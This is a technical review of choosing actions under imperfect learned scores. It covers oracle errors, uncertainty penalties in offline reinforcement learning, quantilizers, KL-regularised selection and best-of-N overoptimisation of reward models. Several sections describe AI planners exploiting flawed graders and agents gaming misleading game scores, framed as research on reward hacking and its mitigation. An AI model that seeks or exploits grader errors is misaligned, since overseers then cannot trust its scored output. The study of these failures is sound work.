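A learned oracle can also make the errors that the benchmark is supposed to detect. Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, found that the UTR oracle scored sequences made entirely of one DNA base at 0.78 and 0.86, although the highest score in the data was 0.73. When they retrained the oracles with five random seeds, three different methods took first place on the protein task. Changing the type of oracle moved conservative models from sixth to eighth or eleventh out of twelve.

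Surana and colleagues then checked whether the proposed UTR sequences had biological properties within the normal range of the data. About 65% of the sequences from conservative models passed, compared with less than 30% of those from gradient ascent. This supports the claim that pessimism keeps a search closer to the data. Several methods that use a generative model of the data had pass rates over 90%. The method that ranked first on UTR under all five oracles had a pass rate below 30%, so its high scores may partly reflect oracle errors.

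Many newer comparisons avoid this problem by using only tasks with a simulator or a complete table of measurements. But they still score a method by the best of its 128 designs, so it can do well with one excellent design and 127 failures. That is reasonable for a laboratory that can test all 128, but not for someone who must choose one action. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) also reports the median design. Ranked by the median on four tasks, gradient ascent on a mean prediction averaged 3.5 and conservative models 5.25. On three of the four tasks, the median design from each method was worse than the best recorded one. None of these scores measures disappointment, because the benchmark doesn't compare a method's predicted value with the oracle's value.

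### An uncertainty penalty on predicted rewards

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply pessimism to offline reinforcement learning. Their method, model-based offline policy optimisation, learns a model that predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and action. An agent then trains inside this model, with a penalty on each predicted reward:

r̃(x, a) = r̂(x, a) − λ · u(x, a)

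Here r̂ is the predicted reward and u measures the model's uncertainty. If u is at least as large as the model's error in predicting the next situation, and λ is large enough for the penalty to cover the future reward lost through that error, then a policy's total penalised reward in the model is a lower bound on its true total reward. The agent maximises this bound, so the argument about v(c) and L(c) applies to whole policies.

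Yu and colleagues also bound how much value the agent can lose because of the penalty. Let ε(π) be the total uncertainty that a policy π encounters in the model, with later steps counting less. The learned policy's true value is at least the true value of π minus 2λε(π), for every π. The factor of two arises because the model may underestimate the value of π by as much as λε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The agent can still choose actions outside the data when their predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

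The penalised method outscored the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 sets of records from simulated robots. It did worse than methods that keep the agent close to recorded behaviour when the records came from a single half-trained agent. Yu and colleagues suggest that such records contain too little variety for the model to generalise.

Two further tasks required the agent to behave in ways the data did not show. In the first, the records showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new task rewarded it for jumping as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. The penalised method averaged 4,017, the unpenalised one 2,971, and the best method that stayed close to the records 1,070. In the second task, an ant-like robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees instead of straight ahead. The penalised method scored 2,531 and the unpenalised one only 14, but a method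 that stayed close to the records reached 2,333. The jumping task is strong evidence that penalising uncertainty can find good behaviour that would be missed by restricting the agent to choices well covered by the data.

The working version lacks the theoretical guarantee, however. It sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the outcome. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no proven relation to the model's true error. They let the user choose λ and advise a larger value if u underestimates the error, but the user can't observe the error.

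### When the models agree on a wrong value

An ensemble reveals uncertainty only if its members disagree. Suppose the seller fits many decision trees, each to a different random sample of the records, with about 400 customers in the top price band. Each tree predicts a constant chance of a sale at all prices above $100, and these predictions average 55% with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. At $10,000, the average predicted revenue is $5,500 and the standard deviation is about $250. With λ = 2, the price still scores about $5,000 and easily ranks first. The seller would need a λ of about 22 to reject it, and a penalty that strong would distort comparisons between ordinary prices.

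The seller can do better by including models of different forms. Averaging the two demand models in the earlier example led the seller to charge $1 million, although the model that favoured this price had a probability of only 1%. Scoring each price by the lower of the two predictions gives $1 million a score of zero, so the seller charges $75. The lowest prediction is a lower bound on the true expected utility whenever the set includes the true model. A low prediction from any one model can rule out an action, however unlikely that model is. This gives more protection than averaging, but an absurdly pessimistic model can rule out a good action, and the seller still has to include the right models.

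The right strength for the penalty is hard to choose. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, tested planners that predict the results of actions from images. They repeated each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and penalised disagreement among the repeats. At its strongest setting, the penalty raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points on an arm-reaching task but lowered it by 13.4 points on a navigation task. On an object-pushing task, a weak penalty raised the rate by 1.4 points and a strong one lowered it by 4.5. A decision-maker who can't test the chosen actions has no direct way to tell which setting is best.

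Zhang and colleagues also removed all training episodes that entered one corner of a room, then set goals in that corner. The penalty didn't consistently help, since the agent had to enter the unfamiliar area to succeed. Updating the model with new experience recovered 38% of the lost success in one test and 48% in another.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If uncertainty penalties work by guarding against errors in the model, a perfect model should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics, which are the simulator's rules for what follows each action. The uncertainty was then zero, so the penalties vanished and all methods that penalise uncertainty became identical.

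Their table gives scores for MOBILE, a leading penalised method, and for RAVL, their own alternative. On the records from half-trained agents, the scores were:

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

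Across nine sets of records, perfect dynamics reduced MOBILE's score by more than 80% in five.

The cause is that these methods train on short simulations, which start from recorded situations and run for only a few steps to stop prediction errors from building up. Some situations, which Sims and colleagues call "edge-of-reach" states, can be reached only on the last step. The agent never acts in them, so training never corrects their estimated values, but those values are still used in the training targets for earlier situations. As in ordinary offline Q-learning, maximisation tends to select the overestimates and spread them to earlier situations.

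Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional world, where episodes lasted 30 steps but each simulation covered only 10. The agent learned to ignore the rewards and head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. It learned correctly when the researchers supplied the right values for these states, which made up only 0.4% of the states encountered in training. In the robot tasks, rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the inflated value estimates, but those sampled in training stayed below 10.

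Sims and colleagues conclude that the earlier penalties had worked largely by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the records, where a learned model is uncertain, so penalising the model's uncertainty discouraged the agent from approaching them. With perfect dynamics, the agent lost this protection.

This result is evidence against penalising the wrong quantity more than against pessimism itself. RAVL is also pessimistic, but it trains an ensemble of value functions and uses their lowest estimate, so it can penalise uncertain values even when the dynamics are known exactly. A seller choosing one price has no later values to estimate, so the edge-of-reach problem doesn't arise. But in longer tasks, a penalty has to cover every learned quantity in the score.

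### Combining pessimism with limits on support

Advocates of pessimism can reply that these failures are a reason to keep the penalty and add other safeguards. Sims and colleagues regard errors in the dynamics as a separate problem and say that a penalty for those errors can easily be combined with RAVL. Yu and colleagues likewise suggest adding a constraint that keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour when the records lack variety.

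Pessimism and limits on support guard against different errors. When all the seller's trees predict that $10,000 will earn $5,500, a penalty on disagreement does little, but a sampler of past prices never proposes $10,000. A limit on support does nothing for the ten boxes of gold coins, because all ten are familiar and available. The noise in the nine unreliable labels has a standard deviation of about 8.2, so a penalty with λ = 2 lowers the estimate for the box marked 60 to about 44, and the box with the accurate label of 50 is correctly chosen.

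Neither safeguard replaces a check on feasibility, since a contract can still rule out a familiar price that all the models agree about.

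## The case for stopping short of the maximum

The first three remedies change the scores or the candidates, but most of their methods still end by choosing the top scorer. The fourth view is that this last step is the mistake, because any fixed scoring rule has errors somewhere and a strong enough search will find them. A decision-maker should therefore accept an action that scores well, even if another scores higher.

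### Seeking high evaluations and avoiding errors

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes this case about AI systems that plan. Many proposals pair an actor, which suggests plans, with a grader, which evaluates them, and train the actor to find the plans with the highest grades. A bad plan that the grader mistakenly rates highly meets that goal as well as a good plan does. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length, so almost any flaw in the grader will give some bad plans high grades. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that an actor of similar ability can't exploit.

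Turner illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy comes to care about working hard, and in another he comes to care about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. At first the two boys behave alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he realises that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates his days more highly when he spends them near the teacher, so he works less and visits the gym more. The same discovery would give the first boy no reason to change, because he cares about working hard.

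In a sequel, Turner distinguishes between using an evaluation and aiming for a high one. Someone who thinks of five plans for the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation to have fun, so they want to avoid plans that only sound fun. Someone whose goal is to find the plan with the highest fun rating would happily choose such a plan. Turner accepts that an argmax is harmless when the scoring rule just lists plans that people have already approved. The danger arises when the designers want a good plan that they could not have specified themselves.

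The seller in the earlier example wants revenue, not high outputs from a decision tree. Most sellers would distrust a tree that forecast $5,500 for a product that has never sold for more than $100. But their doubt would come from general knowledge, which is not available to a program that only maximises the tree's output.

### Whether planning can do without the search

Critics replied that useful planning needs some search for high-scoring plans, and that a planner barred from some plans still picks the highest-scoring one from the rest. People consider few plans, yet they still fall for scams and talk themselves into strange ideologies. An AI system as capable as a whole society would have to search about as much as a society does, and might come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that such ideas may be more common than he had thought, but maintained that a sensible planner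 tries to avoid them, whereas a planner that maximises evaluations looks for them.

Another critic compared the grader to charitable funders, who receive proposals from people trying to impress them. Funders respond by making their evaluations harder to fool, and nobody considers charitable funding doomed. Turner answered that funders cannot avoid applicants who want their approval, but someone designing a system from scratch has no reason to include such applicants.

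Some critics doubted that the cautious planner differs from a maximiser. It might be a maximiser whose grader has an extra criterion, such as whether the plan is of a familiar kind. Turner denied that human brains contain any test that could be run on every possible plan and leave only good ones. He thinks a search for the plan that scores highest by a person's own values would return garbage. Another correspondent pointed out that the hard-working boy might ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. Turner agreed that the boy would be seriously overestimating this plan, and that he could make this mistake without looking for it.

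The critics are right that caring about the real goal does not prevent overestimates. Turner's distinction still matters because it affects how many overestimates the search encounters. But a decision-maker with a learned outcome model also needs an explicit rule for how far to search, which the distinction doesn't provide.

### Quantilizers and their guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule, the quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a precise version of satisficing, the older idea of settling for an action that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer can hand the decision to a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer will rarely hand over the decision if the people it learns from rarely do.

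The rule starts from a trusted base distribution μ, such as the actions that competent people take. It ranks actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have probability q under μ, and draws one of them at random in proportion to μ. Its probability of choosing action a is therefore μ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and zero otherwise. (An action on the boundary gets only part of its share.) In every case,

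Q(a) ≤ μ(a)/q

Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that the decision-maker has not thought of. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ_a (μ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_μ[c]/q

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, even if the score is worthless. If a firm's staff make pricing decisions that cause an average of $2 in unrecorded harm, a 0.01-quantilizer based on those decisions causes an average of at most $200. If staff cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100.

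No rule with the same limit on expected cost has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a rule makes some action t times as likely as it was under μ, and all the hidden cost lies in that action, the expected cost is t times the base level. A rule that guarantees a factor of 1/q must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer maximises the expected score under that cap by raising the best-scoring actions to the cap until the total probability reaches 1.

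### Choosing q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns this into a lower bound on the quantilizer's true value. If the score never underestimates an action, and overestimates by at most k on average over the base distribution, then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q.

For example, let base actions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let k be 0.5. The top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed value is

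100 − 50q − 0.5/q

The guarantee is 49.5 when q = 1, which is plain imitation. It peaks at 90 when q = 0.1, falls back to 49.5 when q = 0.01, and disappears as q approaches zero. A decision-maker who can estimate k from trials of ordinary actions can therefore calculate a suitable q.

The assumption that the score never underestimates can be relaxed to a fixed limit on underestimates, but not dropped. Suppose half the base actions are worth a million dollars more than their scores, and the other half are worth a million dollars less. The score is right on average, so k is zero, but the top-scoring fraction might contain only overestimated actions. Carey proves that when errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. When overestimates are limited but underestimates are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximisation.

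Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games with misleading scores. In the first, a hopping robot was meant to travel forwards but scored points for leaning forwards, and agents trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. In the second, a car had to reach a finishing line but scored points for its distance to the right, and the maximising agents stayed on the right-hand hill. In the third, a pinball player could accumulate points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the maximising agents did this. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agents in all three games.

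A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's abstract is therefore too generous in reporting that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring recordings of human play, so imitation errors may have hidden some of the benefit. In a discussion of risk-averse AI in Forethought's newsletter, one contributor called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* likewise describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

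### A quantilizer compared with the best of 100

Taking the best of 100 candidates also caps the density ratio at 100. The two rules distribute their choices differently, however:

| | Best of 100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of choosing from outside the top 1% | 37% | 0% |
| Chance of choosing from the top 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the base | 3.62 | 4.61 |

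These figures assume that no actions tie. The best of 100 has a density ratio of 100 only at the very top of the ranking, and the ratio is 37 at the 99th percentile. Sometimes none of the 100 candidates is very good, and the chosen action ranks well below that percentile. The quantilizer draws evenly from the top 1%, so it selects more strongly by every measure in the table, with the same worst-case cost.

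Sampling can approximate it. If the decision-maker draws N candidates from μ and picks at random among the top m, each draw has at most a 1/m chance of being chosen, so no action becomes more than N/m times as likely as it was under μ. For example, drawing 10,000 candidates and picking one of the best 100 makes no action more than 100 times as likely.

### A penalty for departing from the base distribution

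A softer rule lets the decision-maker move as far from μ as the predicted gain justifies. It chooses the distribution π that maximises

Σ_a π(a)·u(a) − λ·KL(π‖μ)

where u(a) is the action's expected utility according to the model and λ sets the price of departing from the base. To solve this, define

π*(a) = μ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_a μ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ)

Rearranging gives u(a) = λ·ln(π*(a)/μ(a)) + λ·ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

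λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the solution is π = π*. When λ is very large, the rule imitates μ, and as λ approaches zero, it approaches an argmax over the actions that μ can produce.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has a small example that can show the effect of λ. A text generator has three possible outputs with base probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third output has the highest score and the lowest value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the case to show that a score can be informative about typical outputs and still mislead a maximiser. Applying the rule above to these numbers gives:

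| λ | Chance of the third output | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (imitation) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.400 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mainly shifts probability from the second output to the first. Stronger optimisation then shifts probability from the first to the third. A quantilizer follows the same pattern. With q = 0.5 its expected true value is 0.88, but with q = 0.01 it always chooses the third output.

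Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their base consists of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. They show that, however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true utility, some proxy within that limit beats the base when optimised at some strength, provided that some of the base policies can turn out better than others. (Their λ multiplies the utility, so it works in the opposite direction to the λ here.) The theorem shows that a good setting exists, but a decision-maker who sees only the proxy still has to find it.

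Unlike a quantilizer, this rule is affected by the size of a prediction error. Suppose the seller's base distribution gives a price of $10,000 a probability of one in a million, perhaps because of a typing mistake in the records. The decision tree predicts $5,500 for that price and around $55 for ordinary prices. With λ = $10, the factor exp(5,445/10) far outweighs the small probability, and the rule almost always picks $10,000. To keep the chance of picking it below 1%, λ would have to be about $590, at which a $5 difference between ordinary prices has almost no effect. A 0.01-quantilizer picks $10,000 at most once in 10,000 decisions, whatever the tree predicts for it.

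### Conditional sampling and search with a cost

In the debate over Turner's argument, one participant claimed that sampling from a conditional model is basically the same as searching with a penalty for deviating from the model. If so, sampling a plan from a model of "plans that succeed" would have the same weaknesses as searching for a successful plan.

For distributions the claim is correct. By Bayes' rule, conditioning μ on an event E gives each action the probability

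μ(a)·P(E | a) / P(E)

This is the solution above with λ = 1 and u(a) = ln P(E | a). A quantilizer also fits this pattern because it samples from μ conditioned on the action being in the top fraction q.

The claim fails for a search that returns a single action. Such a search would maximise u(a) + λ·ln μ(a), which penalises each action for being improbable. The KL objective averages this expression over π and adds λ times the entropy of π, −Σ π(a)·ln π(a), which rewards spreading the choice over many actions. Dropping the entropy term can change the result completely. Suppose a language model has a one in 1,000 chance of writing an essay that just repeats the word "good", and otherwise writes one of a billion sensible essays, all equally likely. If every essay is equally positive about its subject, sampling produces the repetitive one once in 1,000 attempts on average. The single-action search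 always returns it, because it is about a million times as probable as any particular sensible essay. Carey similarly argues that, when imitation is combined with optimisation, a method that settles on one action can choose one with almost no probability under μ, so its losses have no useful limit.

Sampling is therefore safer than that kind of search, but only when the condition E is fairly easy to meet. Conditioning on E can make an action up to 1/P(E) times as likely. If only one plan in a million achieves the desired result, a bad plan that appears to achieve it can become a million times as likely.

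### Objections to stopping short

A quantilizer limits expected harm only to a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so it may still permit a disaster. If competent people cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one in every ten decisions. If they cause one in every 100, the quantilizer could cause one every time without exceeding the limit.

Repeated choices weaken the limit further. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose traders buy a certain share on 10% of days, with each day independent of the others, and buying it five days running would crash the market. The chance that they do this in any given five days is one in 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning might buy every day, because buying falls within its top 10% each time. If it ranked whole five-day plans instead,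 the risk would be at most one in 10,000, but the decision-maker would need a trustworthy distribution over long plans.

A poor base removes the protection even for a single decision. If the base gives every conceivable plan equal probability, the top 1% may consist mostly of plans that exploit the scorer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base alongside maximisers. Randomising among high scorers is therefore no safeguard unless the base already favours safe actions. A learned base can also be wrong in the same ways as a learned candidate sampler.

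The cap that limits harm also limits benefit. If people would find a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000, even if its scoring is perfect. One of Turner's critics argued that a developer who gives up the argmax for safety will lose to a competitor who keeps it. Turner replied that an argmax wastes effort, first on finding plans that fool the evaluation and then on protecting the evaluation from them. This is a fair objection to searching every plan, but it does not show that a 100-fold cap is loose enough to solve difficult problems. A developer under competitive pressure will also be tempted to keep reducing q, because each small reduction offers a higher score at little apparent risk.

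## Whether a larger pool of candidates brings the errors back

Anyone who chooses among sampled candidates may also be tempted to keep raising the pool size N, but a larger pool can bring the errors back. The chance of picking a badly overvalued action can rise almost in proportion to N (the Nμ(B) bound), and with an unlimited pool the procedure again becomes an argmax over everything the sampler can produce. The bound describes the worst case, so real errors may be milder.

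The best measurements come from language models, where the same procedure is called best-of-N. A language model generates N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The reward model serves as the outcome model. It learns to predict how people would rate a new answer from pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled.

### A rise followed by a fall

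Measuring the true value of thousands of selected answers would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Then they selected answers by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

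They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. They also tested reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to write answers with high proxy scores. The gains in average gold score closely followed two formulas:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

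Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. For best-of-N, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 candidates. Ten candidates already give 0.83. The gain is still 0.95 with 1,000 candidates and 0.66 with 60,000, and it reaches zero at about 24 million. The decline is slow because d grows only as the square root of ln N.

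Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for pools of up to 60,000. Gold scores fell more slowly with larger proxies, which had smaller values of β. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because a higher proxy score would then always mean a higher gold score on average, by the formula that shrinks an estimate towards the prior mean. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

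One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was a passage about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, so it is also an imperfect proxy for human judgement, and the experiment can't detect the errors this causes.

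These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were from the GPT-3 generation, and the fitted constants should not be applied to current systems. Later work has examined what determines where the peak occurs.

### What sets the best pool size

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate the best pool size to the reward model's accuracy. Let ε be the model's root-mean-square error over the answers that the language model normally writes. Let C measure how rare good answers are, so that C is 10 if an ideal chooser would pick at random from the best tenth of them. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret relative to that chooser is at most

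C/N + ε√N

As the pool grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because there are more chances to select an error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is lowest, at 0.19, when N is about 160. It is 0.33 for a pool of 1,000 and passes 1, the largest regret possible, at about 10,000. Making the reward model ten times as accurate raises the best N less than fivefold, to about 740.

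This is also a worst-case bound, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the regret does grow as ε√N. They add that it may be impossible to know when a larger pool becomes harmful, especially for an individual prompt. A pool size that is best on average can be too large for one prompt and too small for another.

The amount of training data also matters. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) considers a simplified problem in which the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and provides no information about any others. A chooser can therefore do no better than pick the best of 2M answers, so the average gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)). The gain is also at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2M),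 the first limit is the lower one, and selecting harder can't raise it. Since K is roughly ln N − 1 for a pool of N candidates, the useful pool size grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the first limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and pools of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while one based on √M explained 80.3%. A formula based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

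The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy gives every unfamiliar answer an average score, as a correct Bayesian estimate would, so choosing from a larger pool never makes the result worse. Gains reverse only if the proxy gives high scores to some unfamiliar or flawed answers.

### More than one turning point

The effect of N depends entirely on how true value varies with the score. Let m(u) be the average true value of candidates at percentile u of the score, with u running from 0 to 1. For the best of N, the percentile of the chosen candidate has density N·u^(N−1), so its expected true value is

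V(N) = ∫₀¹ m(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight shifts to the highest percentiles. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, conclude that V(N) can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the turning point from a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards.

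Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too strong, because it holds only if m(u) itself changes direction at most once. Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the scores are exact, except that one candidate in 1,000, chosen at random, has a score 100 points too high. The formula then gives:

| Pool size N | Expected true value of the top scorer |
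|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 95.7 |
| 100 | 94.4 |
| 1,000 | 73.5 |
| 2,000 | 70.3 |
| 10,000 | 90.0 |
| 100,000 | 99.0 |

The true value of the chosen candidate falls once the pool is likely to contain a mis-scored candidate, because that candidate is always chosen and is only average. The value recovers when the pool contains many mis-scored candidates, because they all have the same 100-point error, so the one with the highest score is also the best of them. If every mis-scored candidate were worthless, the value would fall towards zero instead. Testing pools of up to 2,000 candidates would not show which of these would happen.

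### Light and heavy tails

In that example, every error was either zero or 100. When errors can be any size, the effect of a very large pool depends on how quickly large errors become rare compared with large true values. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are fairly common and a light tail if they are extremely rare.

Suppose a score s is the sum of a true value v and an independent error e. Let p be the density of true values and q the density of errors. Among candidates with score s, the density of v is proportional to

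p(v) · q(s − v)

Let the true values be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let s be very high. There are three cases:

- If the errors have the same normal distribution, the average true value is s/2. Selecting harder always helps, although half of every high score is error.
- If large errors have an exponential tail, with q(e) proportional to exp(−e/b), the product is proportional to exp(−v²/2 + v/b). This is a normal distribution with mean 1/b, whatever the score. Harder selection eventually stops helping.
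- If large errors follow a power law, with q(e) proportional to e^(−k), then q(s − v) hardly changes over the plausible range of v. The average true value is about k/s, which falls towards zero. With k = 4, candidates that score 100 have an average true value of only about 0.04.

In the third case, a very high score is almost all error, because an enormous error is much more likely than an enormous true value. If we swap the two distributions, so that true values follow the power law and errors are normal, a candidate with a score of 100 is almost certainly worth close to 100.

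A penalty on the KL divergence doesn't remove the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high proxy rewards while being no more useful than the original model. This happens because KL divergence increases only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. If the original model gives an answer once in a million attempts and a new policy gives it 1% of the time, the divergence is less than 0.1. With heavy-tailed errors, the answer's score can be so high that giving it 1% of the time raises the average reward by more than the penalty. When errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful.

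Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that large pools are safe. The three cases above assume that errors are independent of true values, and a reward model that overvalues long answers breaks that assumption. Also, the tails determine the outcome only when selection is extremely strong. In the earlier example, errors are at most 100 points and so have no heavy tail, yet the best of 2,000 is worth 25 points less than the best of 50.

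### Enlarging the pool without selecting harder

In best-of-N, the pool size does two jobs. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but it also makes the selection more extreme. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called inference-time pessimism. It gives each candidate a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The user sets β, and the method chooses λ so that the weights average one. Candidates that score below λ are never selected, and above that point the weight rises in a straight line. If scores lie between 0 and R, no weight can exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, so the target distribution makes no answer more than 11 times as likely as it was originally. Drawing more candidates approximates that distribution better without raising the limit.

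Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, the regret of inference-time pessimism stays within a limit that holds for every sufficiently large pool. With the best β, the method also achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret, up to constants, whereas best-of-N can fail to do so even with the best N. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as the pool grew, while the accuracy of inference-time pessimism did not fall. However, the method can be too strict, because it limits selection equally whether or not a high score is deserved.

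In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalise individual answers that look unfamiliar. Their method, caution, trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network tends to make larger errors on unusual answers, so caution subtracts a multiple of its squared error from each answer's reward score and selects the answer with the highest adjusted score. The penalty has the same purpose as a lower confidence bound but needs only one reward model.

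They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter language model and pools of up to 512 answers. They trained the penalty on school mathematics problems from a set called GSM8K, then also tried it on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and a broader set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the accuracy at the best pool size, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
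|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the harm from a large pool on all three sets, but some decline remained. On the two harder sets, the best rule ignored the reward score and chose the most familiar answer, so combining the penalty with an unreliable score was worse than dropping the score. A user who didn't know the correct answers could not have told that the reward model was so poor at these tasks.

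Some of the gain from using familiarity may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format. The penalty moved that answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000 and moved a correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Larger copying networks reproduced the reward model's features more closely but gave lower accuracy, because they also copied the features of unusual answers well.

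*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the strength of selection separately for each prompt. It scales the reward scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimates how densely they cluster near the maximum. The share of answers scoring within u of the maximum is roughly u^(1/κ), where κ describes the shape of the tail. For u = 0.01, this share is about 10% if κ = 2 and one in 10,000 if κ = 0.5.

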